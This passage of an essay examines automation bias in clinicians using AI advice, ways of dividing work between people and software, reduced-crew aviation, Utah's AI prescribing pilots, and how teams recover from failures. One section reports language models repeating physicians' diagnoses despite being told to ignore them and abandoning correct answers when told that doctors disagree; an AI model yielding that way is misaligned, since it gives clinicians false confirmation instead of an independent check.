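How persuasive such a program is depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of advice, over other evidence. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from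 about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

Language models can also give reasons, which may make them more persuasive, though Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 on how a model's mistakes affect physicians' diagnoses. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and the other half could consult the same recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They did not have to use the advice, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

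The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 20). This difference is averaged across all cases, including three in which both groups had good advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

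The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between good and bad advice, and the harm compared with no advice could be smaller. Some of the physicians with flawed advice were probably misled, but others may only have lacked the help that the first group received. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis anyway does worse than a colleague who got the right answer from ChatGPT, even if the doctor ignored the bad advice completely.

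Evidence that people neglect other information is closer to what Hutchins simulated. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the radiologists had both, their judgments got worse in those cases. It is rational to rely less on the history when AI makes reading the image more precise, but the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as ideal weighting would justify. The radiologists worked as hard as before but paid less attention to the history. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found in separate experiments that physicians also struggle to learn from results that contradict an AI's suggestions.

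Other studies have found doctors harder to persuade. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct assessment for a wrong AI suggestion only about 7 percent of the time. They were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first view, even a correct one. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists doing the second reading of a mammogram were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from AI than if it came from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision.

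Much of the difference may come from timing. The pathologists had already made an assessment before they saw the suggestion. In the simulation, new evidence makes a difference only in the officer's first few rounds, so a persuasive adviser has more effect at the beginning than later.

### Judging the case first

One remedy is to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered on their own before seeing it and could then change their answers. The first group scored 85 percent. The second scored 82 percent, up from 75 percent before they saw the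 AI's analysis.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The group that saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient. That is evidence against the remedy, at least when the adviser is good. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so physicians would usually have gained by following it closely.

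*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* found the opposite. Physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses, and they did best when the AI's advice came after their initial diagnosis. Those who received the advice later studied the clinical information more thoroughly than those who received both together, and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu reports that even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, particularly when it came with an explanation. An experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, also found that judging first gave some protection against misleading advice, although a classroom problem is very different from a diagnosis.

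These results are easier to reconcile if we separate what a first judgment does when the advice is wrong from what it does when the advice is right. Let q be the share of advice that is wrong. Let g be how much a first judgment lowers the chance of a wrong final answer when the advice is wrong, and h how much it raises that chance when the advice is right. Leaving time aside, a first judgment reduces errors overall if

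q × g > (1 − q) × h

When half the advice is wrong, as in the trial in Pakistan, g only has to be larger than h, but when one recommendation in ten is wrong, g has to be more than nine times as large. A trial with many planted errors will therefore make the remedy look better than it would be with an accurate program. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, although a hospital might reasonably accept several small ones to avoid a fatal one.

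The loss h need not be large. In a small study of difficult hormone disorders, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior specialists make a diagnosis and then review the output of an AI agent. When the specialists' first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the agent's, they corrected it in 35 to 47 percent of cases. The agent's top diagnosis was right in only 57 percent of all cases, so it could not have corrected every mistake. The specialists also sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion, so making a first judgment does not remove automation bias.

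The AI's judgment has to be independent too. Everett and colleagues found that all three of a physician's initial diagnoses also appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 3 percent of sampled cases when the AI went first, but in 48 percent when it had received the physician's answers. Those answers sometimes influenced the AI even though it was instructed to disregard them. A physician who finds all three diagnoses on the AI's list may take this as confirmation when the AI has partly repeated them.

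*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tests this weakness in models that have already answered correctly by telling them that a physician, three physicians or a hospital committee disagrees. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) shows that a physician's influence can help as well as harm. In the simulation's terms, the physician and the AI are two members who can push each other toward the same interpretation. It is safer to withhold the physician's view until the model has answered than to tell the model to ignore it, and the same is true when one agent reviews another's work.

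Another approach is to show doctors when to be suspicious. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights let doctors concentrate on the doubtful cases. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves. The lights also give no warning if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, because the light will then be green.

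### Time and emergencies

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 seconds when the AI went first. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. Judging first would therefore add between 19 and 31 minutes to a day with twenty such cases. The extra time is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but it is a lot to add to routine cases that the doctor and the AI would nearly always get right.

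Making a first judgment without the AI can also use up some of the time that AI saves. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance reduced the average time to read a brain scan from 179 to 136 seconds. Radiologists who had to finish a full reading before seeing the AI's marks would probably lose most of that saving.

The timing trials used written cases, so no patient got worse while the physician thought. Decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, give some idea of the pressure in urgent care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians made treatment decisions for complex cases, also written, in a median of 106 seconds. Without AI advice, they chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47 percent). An extra minute would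 add a lot to that time, and the resulting judgment would often be less than ideal.

Sometimes a warning has to come before any human judgment because its purpose is to get someone to look. A program that finds a possible blood clot in a lung scan can alert a radiologist who would otherwise have opened the scan much later. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which covers 148 radiologists who received such alerts, measures separately how much earlier they opened the scans and how long they took to read them. A hospital could keep most of the benefit by moving the scan to the front of the queue and hiding the program's marks until the radiologist has looked at the scan. The radiologist would still know that something had made the scan urgent, so the reading would not be completely independent.

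In an emergency, it is safer for people to act on a system's recommendation without first forming their own judgment when the delay is likely to do more harm than a wrong recommendation that their judgment might have caught. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner is the clearest case, because pilots are expected to start climbing or descending within about five seconds of its command. They don't have time to work out where the other airplane is first, so engineers and regulators have to decide beforehand whether pilots should trust the system.

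In most hospital emergencies, a doctor has time to say "I think it's the lungs" before looking at the screen. This takes two seconds and gives the rest of the team something to compare with the AI's answer. If there are two doctors, one can start treatment based on the AI's answer while the other examines the patient without having seen it, then reports to whoever is in charge. This resembles Hutchins's group in which the person in charge heard from members who had not influenced each other. This advice is a guess based on a simulation and some written cases, so a hospital should rehearse the procedure before relying on it with a patient.

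## How work is divided between people and software agents

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks people do, which machines do, and which they do together. A hospital or airline makes this decision whenever it installs a new program, even if nobody writes it down. Engineers have mostly relied on two tools: a list from 1951 and a ten-level scale from 1978.

### The list and the scale

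In a report on air navigation and traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better.

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Reacting quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognizing patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
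| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many complex things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The designer breaks the work into tasks and assigns each one to people or machines, using a list of what each does better. Some entries on the list are out of date, since computers now store more than any person can, and software recognizes patterns in mammograms well enough to take over some of the second readings. But a designer can correct the entries and keep the method, so objections to the method matter more.

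The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the scale for remote-controlled underwater machines. The version most researchers use comes from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
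| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The same system can be automated to different degrees in gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, tracks other aircraft with no help from the pilots, but it usually only recommends a climb or descent, which the pilots then carry out.

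In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, Naikar and colleagues (2023) think both tools are a poor basis for designing teams that include AI, though they accept that research with the scale has been useful. That research has shown, for instance, that people who only supervise automation have trouble noticing when it goes wrong, working out why, and stepping in effectively.

### One person, one machine, one task

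Their main objection is that the tools lead a designer to picture one person using one machine for one well-defined task. An emergency control room has many people and several programs, and its tasks change as people drop, postpone or take on jobs in response to unforeseen events.

When designers use the 1951 list, engineers tend to automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, including watching the automation for hours, which people do badly. The list also requires designers to treat abilities as fixed, even though a program that plans better routes than any dispatcher on an ordinary day may plan worse ones during a flood, when its map is out of date. And if every task must be assigned to either a person or a program, designers never consider tasks that the two could do together or pass back and forth.

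Another weakness of the scale is that, from level 2 up, it is useful only if the computer can produce options worth considering. Naikar and colleagues cite a study of military transport planning in which the computer's schedules were usually obsolete because circumstances had changed, including the commander's priorities. When the planners could adjust the program's settings and add their own options, they considered more solutions than they might have found alone.

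A person who approves or vetoes a program's suggestion must be able to judge it. Chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. At level 7 and above, the program acts before a person can approve or veto the action, which is risky if the program can be wrong with high confidence. Naikar and colleagues therefore doubt that any level above the first suits unpredictable work.

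That is slightly overstated, because a dispatcher who knows that a bridge on the route is closed can veto a plan without understanding all of it. The objection about teams is harder to answer. A designer could choose a level for every pair of person and program, but five dispatchers and thirty drivers would need 35 levels, and none of them would show that one dispatcher heard about the bridge from another at the next desk.

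In newer research, tasks can move between people and machines, but most of this work still builds on the scale and covers one person with one machine. The studies of drone crews with a software pilot are among the few exceptions.

### Starting from the whole system

Naikar and colleagues propose that designers start with the whole work system, which they describe using three theories. One of these, distributed cognition, gives them a unit of analysis that includes people, technology and their surroundings. Another, joint cognitive systems, leads them to focus on results, so the designer asks whether the whole system can handle a surprise before asking how its parts communicate.

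Through self-organization, a team can rearrange its work without a plan or a central coordinator. Each person acts on what they can see, within limits set by the team's purpose, values and resources. If the new arrangement suits the situation, people keep it until the situation changes again.

The evidence comes from field studies of human teams. Naikar and Elix (2016) bring together several of them in *Integrated System Design*. On US Navy aircraft carriers, the official hierarchy is strict, but during complex operations junior sailors make critical decisions without asking their superiors, especially when time is short. In surgery, an anesthetist may help the scrub nurse if the nurse who normally fetches things is busy. At a large fire department, the first captain to arrive takes command and builds an organization as more crews come in. The firefighters also break rules when they have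 to. One procedure forbids attacking a fire from opposite sides, because one team can push the fire into the other, but a firefighter described an incident where this was the main tactic.

A designer who treats people and machines as one unit can't decide which of them should do a task, and Naikar and colleagues find it unclear how far the joint cognitive systems view allows for that decision. Their own method, cognitive work analysis, postpones the decision until the designer has worked out what the system is for, what activity this requires, and how anyone might carry it out. The designer then lists the people and programs that could do each part, removing one only for a definite reason, such as being in the wrong place. The finished design has to support every person and program left on the list.

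### An ambulance control room

Their main example is hypothetical, though it draws on studies of real ambulance dispatch. One caller reports a broken leg and another a heart attack. A program assigns the nearest ambulance with first-aid staff to the broken leg and the nearest one whose staff can perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation to the heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the ambulance assigned to the broken leg is closer to the heart attack, and sends both ambulances to the heart attack so that the first crew can do what it can until the second arrives.

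Suppose the two ambulances are four and eleven minutes from the heart attack patient. The dispatcher's change gets an ambulance to that patient seven minutes sooner, but the person with the broken leg waits longer. On a busy night the dispatcher might not have time to look for such improvements, and accepting the program's answer would be reasonable. The best division of work therefore depends partly on how many calls are waiting.

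Then a major accident injures hundreds of people, some with an unfamiliar kind of chemical burn. The dispatchers consult medical staff and start sending particular crews and equipment to the burn victims. The program keeps assigning ambulances to ordinary calls by its usual rules, and each side adjusts to the other's decisions.

Route planning is divided in the same way. The program calculates the fastest route to a patient, but a dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour to the driver. At the blockage, the driver sees a way around through a golf course and takes it. The program then calculates a new route from the ambulance's current position. Under the 1951 list, route planning would go to the machine because it is a calculation. Here the program, the dispatcher, the colleague and the driver all contribute, and the dispatcher learned of the blockage only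 because the colleague was talking within earshot.

The example shows that the program must plan from the ambulance's actual position instead of directing the driver back to the original route, and that it must treat a dispatcher's decision as settled. Everything in the example turns out well, but in a real control room, two dispatchers might redirect the same ambulance, or the program might send away one that a dispatcher was saving for the burn victims. People can rearrange work safely only if they can see what others have already committed to, so dispatchers would need a quick way to mark an ambulance as reserved on a shared display.

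Naikar and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet demonstrated their method on a self-organizing team that included AI. They also expected it to take much more effort than analyzing one person and one machine.

### The case for fixed roles

Flexible teams are hard to test. If a team has ten tasks, and a person, a program or both together could do each one, the number of possible arrangements is

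3¹⁰ = 59,049

When people and software agents can trade roles, there are too many possible arrangements for an instructor to teach or an inspector to examine. After an accident, investigators may struggle to establish who was supposed to be doing what. Fixed roles leave only one arrangement to teach and inspect.

Aviation regulation depends on how work is divided between pilots and equipment, as Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) explain in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The manufacturer of a large airliner has to show that the smallest permitted crew can control the flight path, avoid collisions, navigate, communicate, run and monitor the engines and systems, and make command decisions. Some small jets are approved for a single pilot, but the approval applies to the cockpit that EASA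 evaluated, and an operator generally can't make significant changes to the equipment without new approval. Training also depends on the size of the crew. In 2014 EASA proposed at least 24 hours of initial teamwork training for pilots in multi-pilot crews, and at least 8 hours for those who fly complex aircraft alone.

Defining roles early can also protect people from impossible jobs. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, argue that no interface can help a person supervise a program that handles more data than any human can follow. In their method, a project team observes how people do the work now and proposes tasks for the AI. The team then gives the work left to people two ratings of low, medium or high, one for whether they will keep using the knowledge they need and one for whether they will keep learning. The team repeats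 this until the human role is acceptable, and only then designs the interface.

An invented company that plans heating and ventilation systems illustrates the method. AI could analyze data from the company's earlier projects, and under the 1951 list it would be assigned this task. But engineers who no longer studied the data would lose the knowledge they need to judge a plan, so in the final design they analyze the data themselves, without AI support. When they plan a system, they propose their own options, and the AI lists evidence for and against each one.

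A compromise is to let tasks move between people and software only by rules that designers set in advance, which an inspector can at least examine. In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues describe CODA, a system that uses traffic data and physiological signals of a controller's workload, attention, stress and fatigue to predict how busy the controller is about to be. It then takes over some tasks in advance. In early tests, controllers reported significantly less workload in heavy traffic and detected conflicts between aircraft faster. But the controller has to know at every moment whether the software is keeping two aircraft apart, because otherwise the controller and the software may each leave the job to the other.

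Fixed and flexible roles can coexist. In the fire department that Naikar and Elix describe, formal ranks stayed the same while decisions passed temporarily to whoever knew most about the problem. For a team that includes software, it seems sensible to fix who has the final say and which checks nobody may skip, and to let people help each other with the rest. Listing those checks is difficult because people do some of them without being assigned to, and a designer may not discover these until the person who did them has left.

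### Fewer pilots in the cockpit

Manufacturers and regulators are considering two ways to reduce the crew of an airliner. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots work during takeoff and landing, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone for the whole flight.

In *The Future Flight Deck*, Stanton, Harris and Starr (2016) used cognitive work analysis to compare today's two-pilot crew with four possible single-pilot arrangements, including support from the ground. They worked out which people and systems could perform each function, then treated the exchanges between them as a network. Their models suggested that a crew divided between the air and the ground could be structurally at least as resilient as two pilots in the cockpit.

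A network model can show who is able to exchange information, but not how much they learn from each other. For example, someone in the next seat can see that the pilot has turned pale or is staring at the wrong instrument, while someone on the ground gets only what the pilot says and what the aircraft transmits.

US figures for 1980 to 1989, cited by Rutten and colleagues, suggest how valuable a second pilot is when the first can't fly. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 such incidents and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. These were different kinds of operation and the data are old, so the comparison doesn't measure the risk for a modern airliner with better automation.

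Complete incapacitation is rare, but milder problems may not be. EASA's contractors surveyed 6,300 people, of whom 4,161 gave information on the subject. On average, crew members noticed a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or about once in every fifty ten-hour flights. The survey didn't define "subtle," and the answers probably include pilots who were just very tired, but nobody could report a case that the other pilot had missed.

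The second pilot also makes many of the small checks in the landing procedure. Software could take over some of these checks much more easily than others.

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | What the crew may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reads speeds aloud and hears them read back | A computer sends the speeds straight to the display | A chance for a person to notice an odd number |
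| Compares the speed markers with the card | A program recalculates the speeds from a separate measurement of weight | Little, if the measurement is truly separate |
| Calls out when the speed is more than five knots off | An automatic voice | Very little |
| Does a job that reminds the other pilot of the next one | Timed prompts | A prompt that fits what the other pilot is doing |
| Notices that the other pilot is ill, confused or asleep | Cameras, body sensors or a button to press regularly | Reliable detection, at least for now |

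In the 727 simulation, the first officer apparently prompted the captain's checks by setting the flaps. Such reminders are easy to overlook because no list of a first officer's duties would include them. A pilot alone in the cockpit has to remember the checks or rely on a program to prompt them at the right time.

Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, write that sensors for detecting pilot incapacitation are either unavailable or not reliable enough. Near the ground, detection would have to be almost instant. Rutten and colleagues mention a simpler device, like the one train drivers must operate regularly to show they can still drive. It might detect a pilot who has fainted, but a confused pilot could keep operating it.

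Even a healthy second pilot is a limited safeguard while asleep in the back. A pilot woken by an alarm may be groggy for a while (sleep inertia) and has missed everything the other pilot saw and did in the meantime. The two pilots then have to rebuild their common ground just when something has gone wrong.

EASA has put reduced crews on hold. Using today's cockpits as the reference, it concluded in 2025 that it could not sufficiently demonstrate that flights with one pilot alone in cruise would be as safe as flights with two. Its main concerns were monitoring for incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs, presumably including using the toilet. This doesn't prove that reduced crews are less safe. EASA designed the project's experiments to reveal problems in normal flight and after system failures, and they had too few participants to measure how likely each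 problem was. But airlines already fly very safely, so it is fair to expect advocates of reduced crews to prove that the change would be as safe.

By January 2025, EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency first wants further research and new cockpit technology. Without regulators' support, Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may stay at the research stage for some years (Dubois, *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*).

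EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning distinguishes two ways that AI can work with pilots, cooperation and collaboration. A cooperating program helps a pilot toward the pilot's own goal and follows a division of tasks that designers set in advance. A collaborating program works with the pilot toward a shared goal, shares an understanding of the situation, and can change the division of tasks as they go. The guidance therefore allows for the flexible teamwork that Naikar and colleagues want, but it does not reduce the number of pilots an airliner needs.

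### Prescriptions from an AI in Utah

According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Utah began a one-year pilot in October 2026 in which an AI can issue new acne prescriptions to adults through an app from Nolla Health. The AI uses facial photographs and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatment plans. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

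*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician review in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward each day. After that, physicians check a sample each week. The pilot thus moves from level 5 to level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale.

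The scale fits this case better than it fits the ambulance control room, because the task is narrow and each patient deals with one program. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also fixes the roles in writing. The company must follow a set safety protocol, all parties must sign any change, and the company may not disclaim legal liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output.

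Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4 percent, a physician would object to about four prescriptions among the first 100 patients and could stop each one. Among the next 500 patients, about 20 would receive a prescription before a physician objected to it. Some of these objections would be differences of opinion, since two good dermatologists may prescribe different creams for the same patient.

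Rare problems are harder to find. A fault that affects one patient in 200 has a 39 percent chance of appearing at least once in the first 100 patients and a 92 percent chance in the next 500, by the same arithmetic as for invented sentences in clinical notes. The second stage is therefore much better for discovering such faults, even though it protects individual patients less. The calculation assumes that the physician recognizes the fault, which is doubtful if the physician sees only the same photographs and answers as the AI.

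Weekly sampling can reveal a recurring fault but will miss most individual errors. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers would then sample about 10 percent. At that rate, about nine out of ten wrong prescriptions would never reach a reviewer.

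The Doctronic pilot also shows that removing an appointment can remove a safety check. When a patient sees a doctor for a renewal, the visit is a reminder to measure blood pressure and ask about side effects. Software that renews the prescription without a visit takes away that reminder, even if every renewal follows the rules. The AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, but a pharmacist can, as a comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out. In an April 2026 letter, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

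The checks lost when an app replaces a doctor's visit are less obvious for acne because the drugs carry less risk. A doctor who examines a patient's face may also notice a suspicious mole on the neck, or hear about a pregnancy that makes some acne creams a bad choice. The app can ask about pregnancy, but nobody will think of every useful question to include. Nolla hopes that handling routine cases will give dermatologists more time for patients at risk of skin cancer. That could save more lives than chance discoveries during acne appointments, and many of the app's users might not have seen a doctor at all. Whether the app improves care overall depends on how many users would otherwise have seen a doctor and how many would have gone without care, so the state should ask patients which they would have done.

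Both pilots could restore some of the missing checks without bringing back every appointment. Doctronic's program could require a recent blood pressure reading before it renews lisinopril, and send patients without one to a pharmacist. For acne, the physician who checks the weekly sample could call a few of the patients and ask how their skin is doing, to get information the AI never had.

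## How teams reorganize after a failure and keep their skills

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the navigation team of the *Palau* coped when the ship lost its gyrocompass while entering harbor, after a breakdown in the engineering plant. A gyrocompass finds true north with a spinning wheel, and on this ship it also supplied the scale that the sailors read at their alidades.

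### The arithmetic of a lost compass

With the gyrocompass working, a sailor reads a landmark's direction from true north and the plotter can draw it at once. Without it, the sailor can still read the relative bearing, which is the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. Someone then has to add the direction the ship is pointing, and the only compass left is a magnetic one, which has two errors. Variation is the difference between magnetic and true north in that part of the world. Deviation comes from the ship's own steel and changes as the ship turns, so navigators look it up in a table. Counting errors to the east as positive,

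true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

If a tower is 40 degrees to the right of the bow, the compass shows 350 degrees, the deviation is 2 degrees and the variation is 14 degrees, these add up to 406 degrees. Subtracting a full circle of 360 gives a true bearing of 46 degrees.

That makes three additions for each bearing and nine for each fix. But the last three terms are the same for all three landmarks if the sailors take their sightings at the same time. A team that adds those terms first gets the ship's true heading, 6 degrees in this example, and then needs only one more addition for each landmark, or five in all. This order also makes the work easier to divide, because one person can calculate the heading while another waits for the sightings, and they have to pass only one number between them. But the answer is the same in any order, so a team that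 uses the slower one gets no hint that a quicker one exists.

Timing also matters more than before. If the ship is turning half a degree a second and someone reads the compass ten seconds late, every bearing will be five degrees off. For a landmark 2,000 yards away, that moves the pencil line about 175 yards to one side.

The team tried different ways to do the sums and to share them, in what Hutchins calls a rather chaotic search, before it settled on a stable arrangement. In hindsight, the arrangement looked like one a good designer would have chosen. The members had thought some of it through, but they came to divide the mental work as each person did whatever seemed to need doing at the time. For instance, a recorder who sees the plotter falling behind might add two of the numbers before passing them on. If the plotter finds it easier to start from that subtotal, both will probably do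 the same for the next bearing, and they will have a new procedure that neither of them proposed.

Hutchins argues that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did. This is hard to prove, since a sailor may understand an arrangement but be too busy to describe it. Designers need only the weaker claim that the team reached a good division of labor without anyone planning it. Keller and Bazerman add that the improvised procedures soon became regular ones. But the crew had to find this arrangement on a large ship in confined water without its main compass, and rehearsing beforehand would be preferable.

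The recovery was possible because the sailors knew a good deal about each other's jobs, so more than one of them could do any given part of the calculation. They could also see and hear much of each other's work. According to *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, the posts on the bridge were close enough together for senior staff to oversee the others and help. Years later, Hutchins returned to his videos with the hypothesis that the team's robustness came partly from how navigators use their bodies (*Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*). The task also consisted of small steps that people could pass to one another. A program that turned sightings directly into a position would remove these steps, so if it stopped, the crew would have no subtotals to continue from.

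### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings no longer matched. A few seconds after 2:10 a.m., the autopilot disconnected.

The airplane was in steady flight at that moment. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the airplane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute while losing speed. Within about a minute it was outside its flight limits, and it stalled. The captain came back about 40 seconds later and could not work out what was happening. The airplane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone on board died.

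In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton used the official investigation report and a transcript of the cockpit voice recording to map the information in use in each phase of the accident. They also listed information that, according to the report, the pilots or the cockpit systems should have had but did not, although much of it existed somewhere.

| Information | Where it was | Who lacked it |
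|---|---|---|
| Ice had blocked the speed probes | On no cockpit display | Both co-pilots |
| One pilot was holding the nose up | In that pilot's hand | The other co-pilot, and later the captain |
| The computers no longer protected the airplane from stalling | On the displays | Probably the pilot at the controls |
| The airplane was stalling | In an audible warning that sounded 75 times | Apparently all three pilots |
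| The airplane was losing height | On its instruments | Controllers in Dakar, who had no data link to it |

The second row matters most for teamwork. On an A330, each pilot steers with a small stick at the side of the seat, and one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving theirs. Near the end, the co-pilot at the controls told the captain that he had been holding the stick back the whole time. His colleague took over and pushed the nose down, but it was too late.

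The *Palau*'s navigators knew which instrument they had lost, and the earlier fixes were still on the chart. The co-pilots received a series of messages that did not identify the underlying problem. Several of the airplane's computers had detected the airspeed problem, but each reported only the effects on its own functions. The crew had to infer the common cause from these effects while alarms sounded and the airplane climbed steeply.

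The captain was worse off in one respect, because a glance at the altitude could have suggested that little had changed. The airplane had climbed while he was away, and when he returned it was falling fast but was close to the height at which he had left it. He needed to know what had happened in the last 90 seconds, but the two people who could have told him were too overloaded to do so.

The investigators described the cause as a chain of events from the blocked probes through the wrong control inputs to the crew's failure to recognize the stall. Salmon and colleagues object that this emphasizes three people's lack of awareness, when the whole system of crew, displays and aircraft had lost track of its own state. They note that the first failure involved only machines, when the probes sent false speeds to the computers.

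The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the investigators also blamed missing training and unclear displays and recommended changes to both. Salmon and colleagues took their evidence from the investigators' report, so their analysis reinterprets the same facts and can't confirm or refute the report. The analysis also involves judgment, and an analyst working separately agreed with the other two on only 75 percent of the missing items. It is still useful to ask, as their analysis does, who or what could have passed each missing fact to the person who needed it. For the control inputs, they suggest that the pilots should say what they are doing and that the sticks should also give feedback.

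The two accounts conflict over the captain's handover before his rest. Salmon and colleagues count several gaps in it. The captain had not responded with a decision when the co-pilot suggested climbing above the clouds, left no instructions for crossing the bad weather, and had not settled who would do what. The investigators found no gap that would have changed later events if it had been filled. They are probably right about the weather, since a briefing on clouds would not have told the co-pilot to lower the nose. Their conclusion is harder to accept for the roles. The captain had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot in charge, and once the trouble began the other co-pilot took the lead without either of them saying so. At one point he took the controls, and his colleague immediately took them back without explanation.

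In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible," according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks such as probe icing and inadequate pilot training (Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*). Airbus (2026) replied that the judgment contradicted the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case, and said it would appeal. Because a criminal court decides who broke the law, designers can't learn from its verdict which missing piece of information would have helped most.

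### Learning the jobs in order

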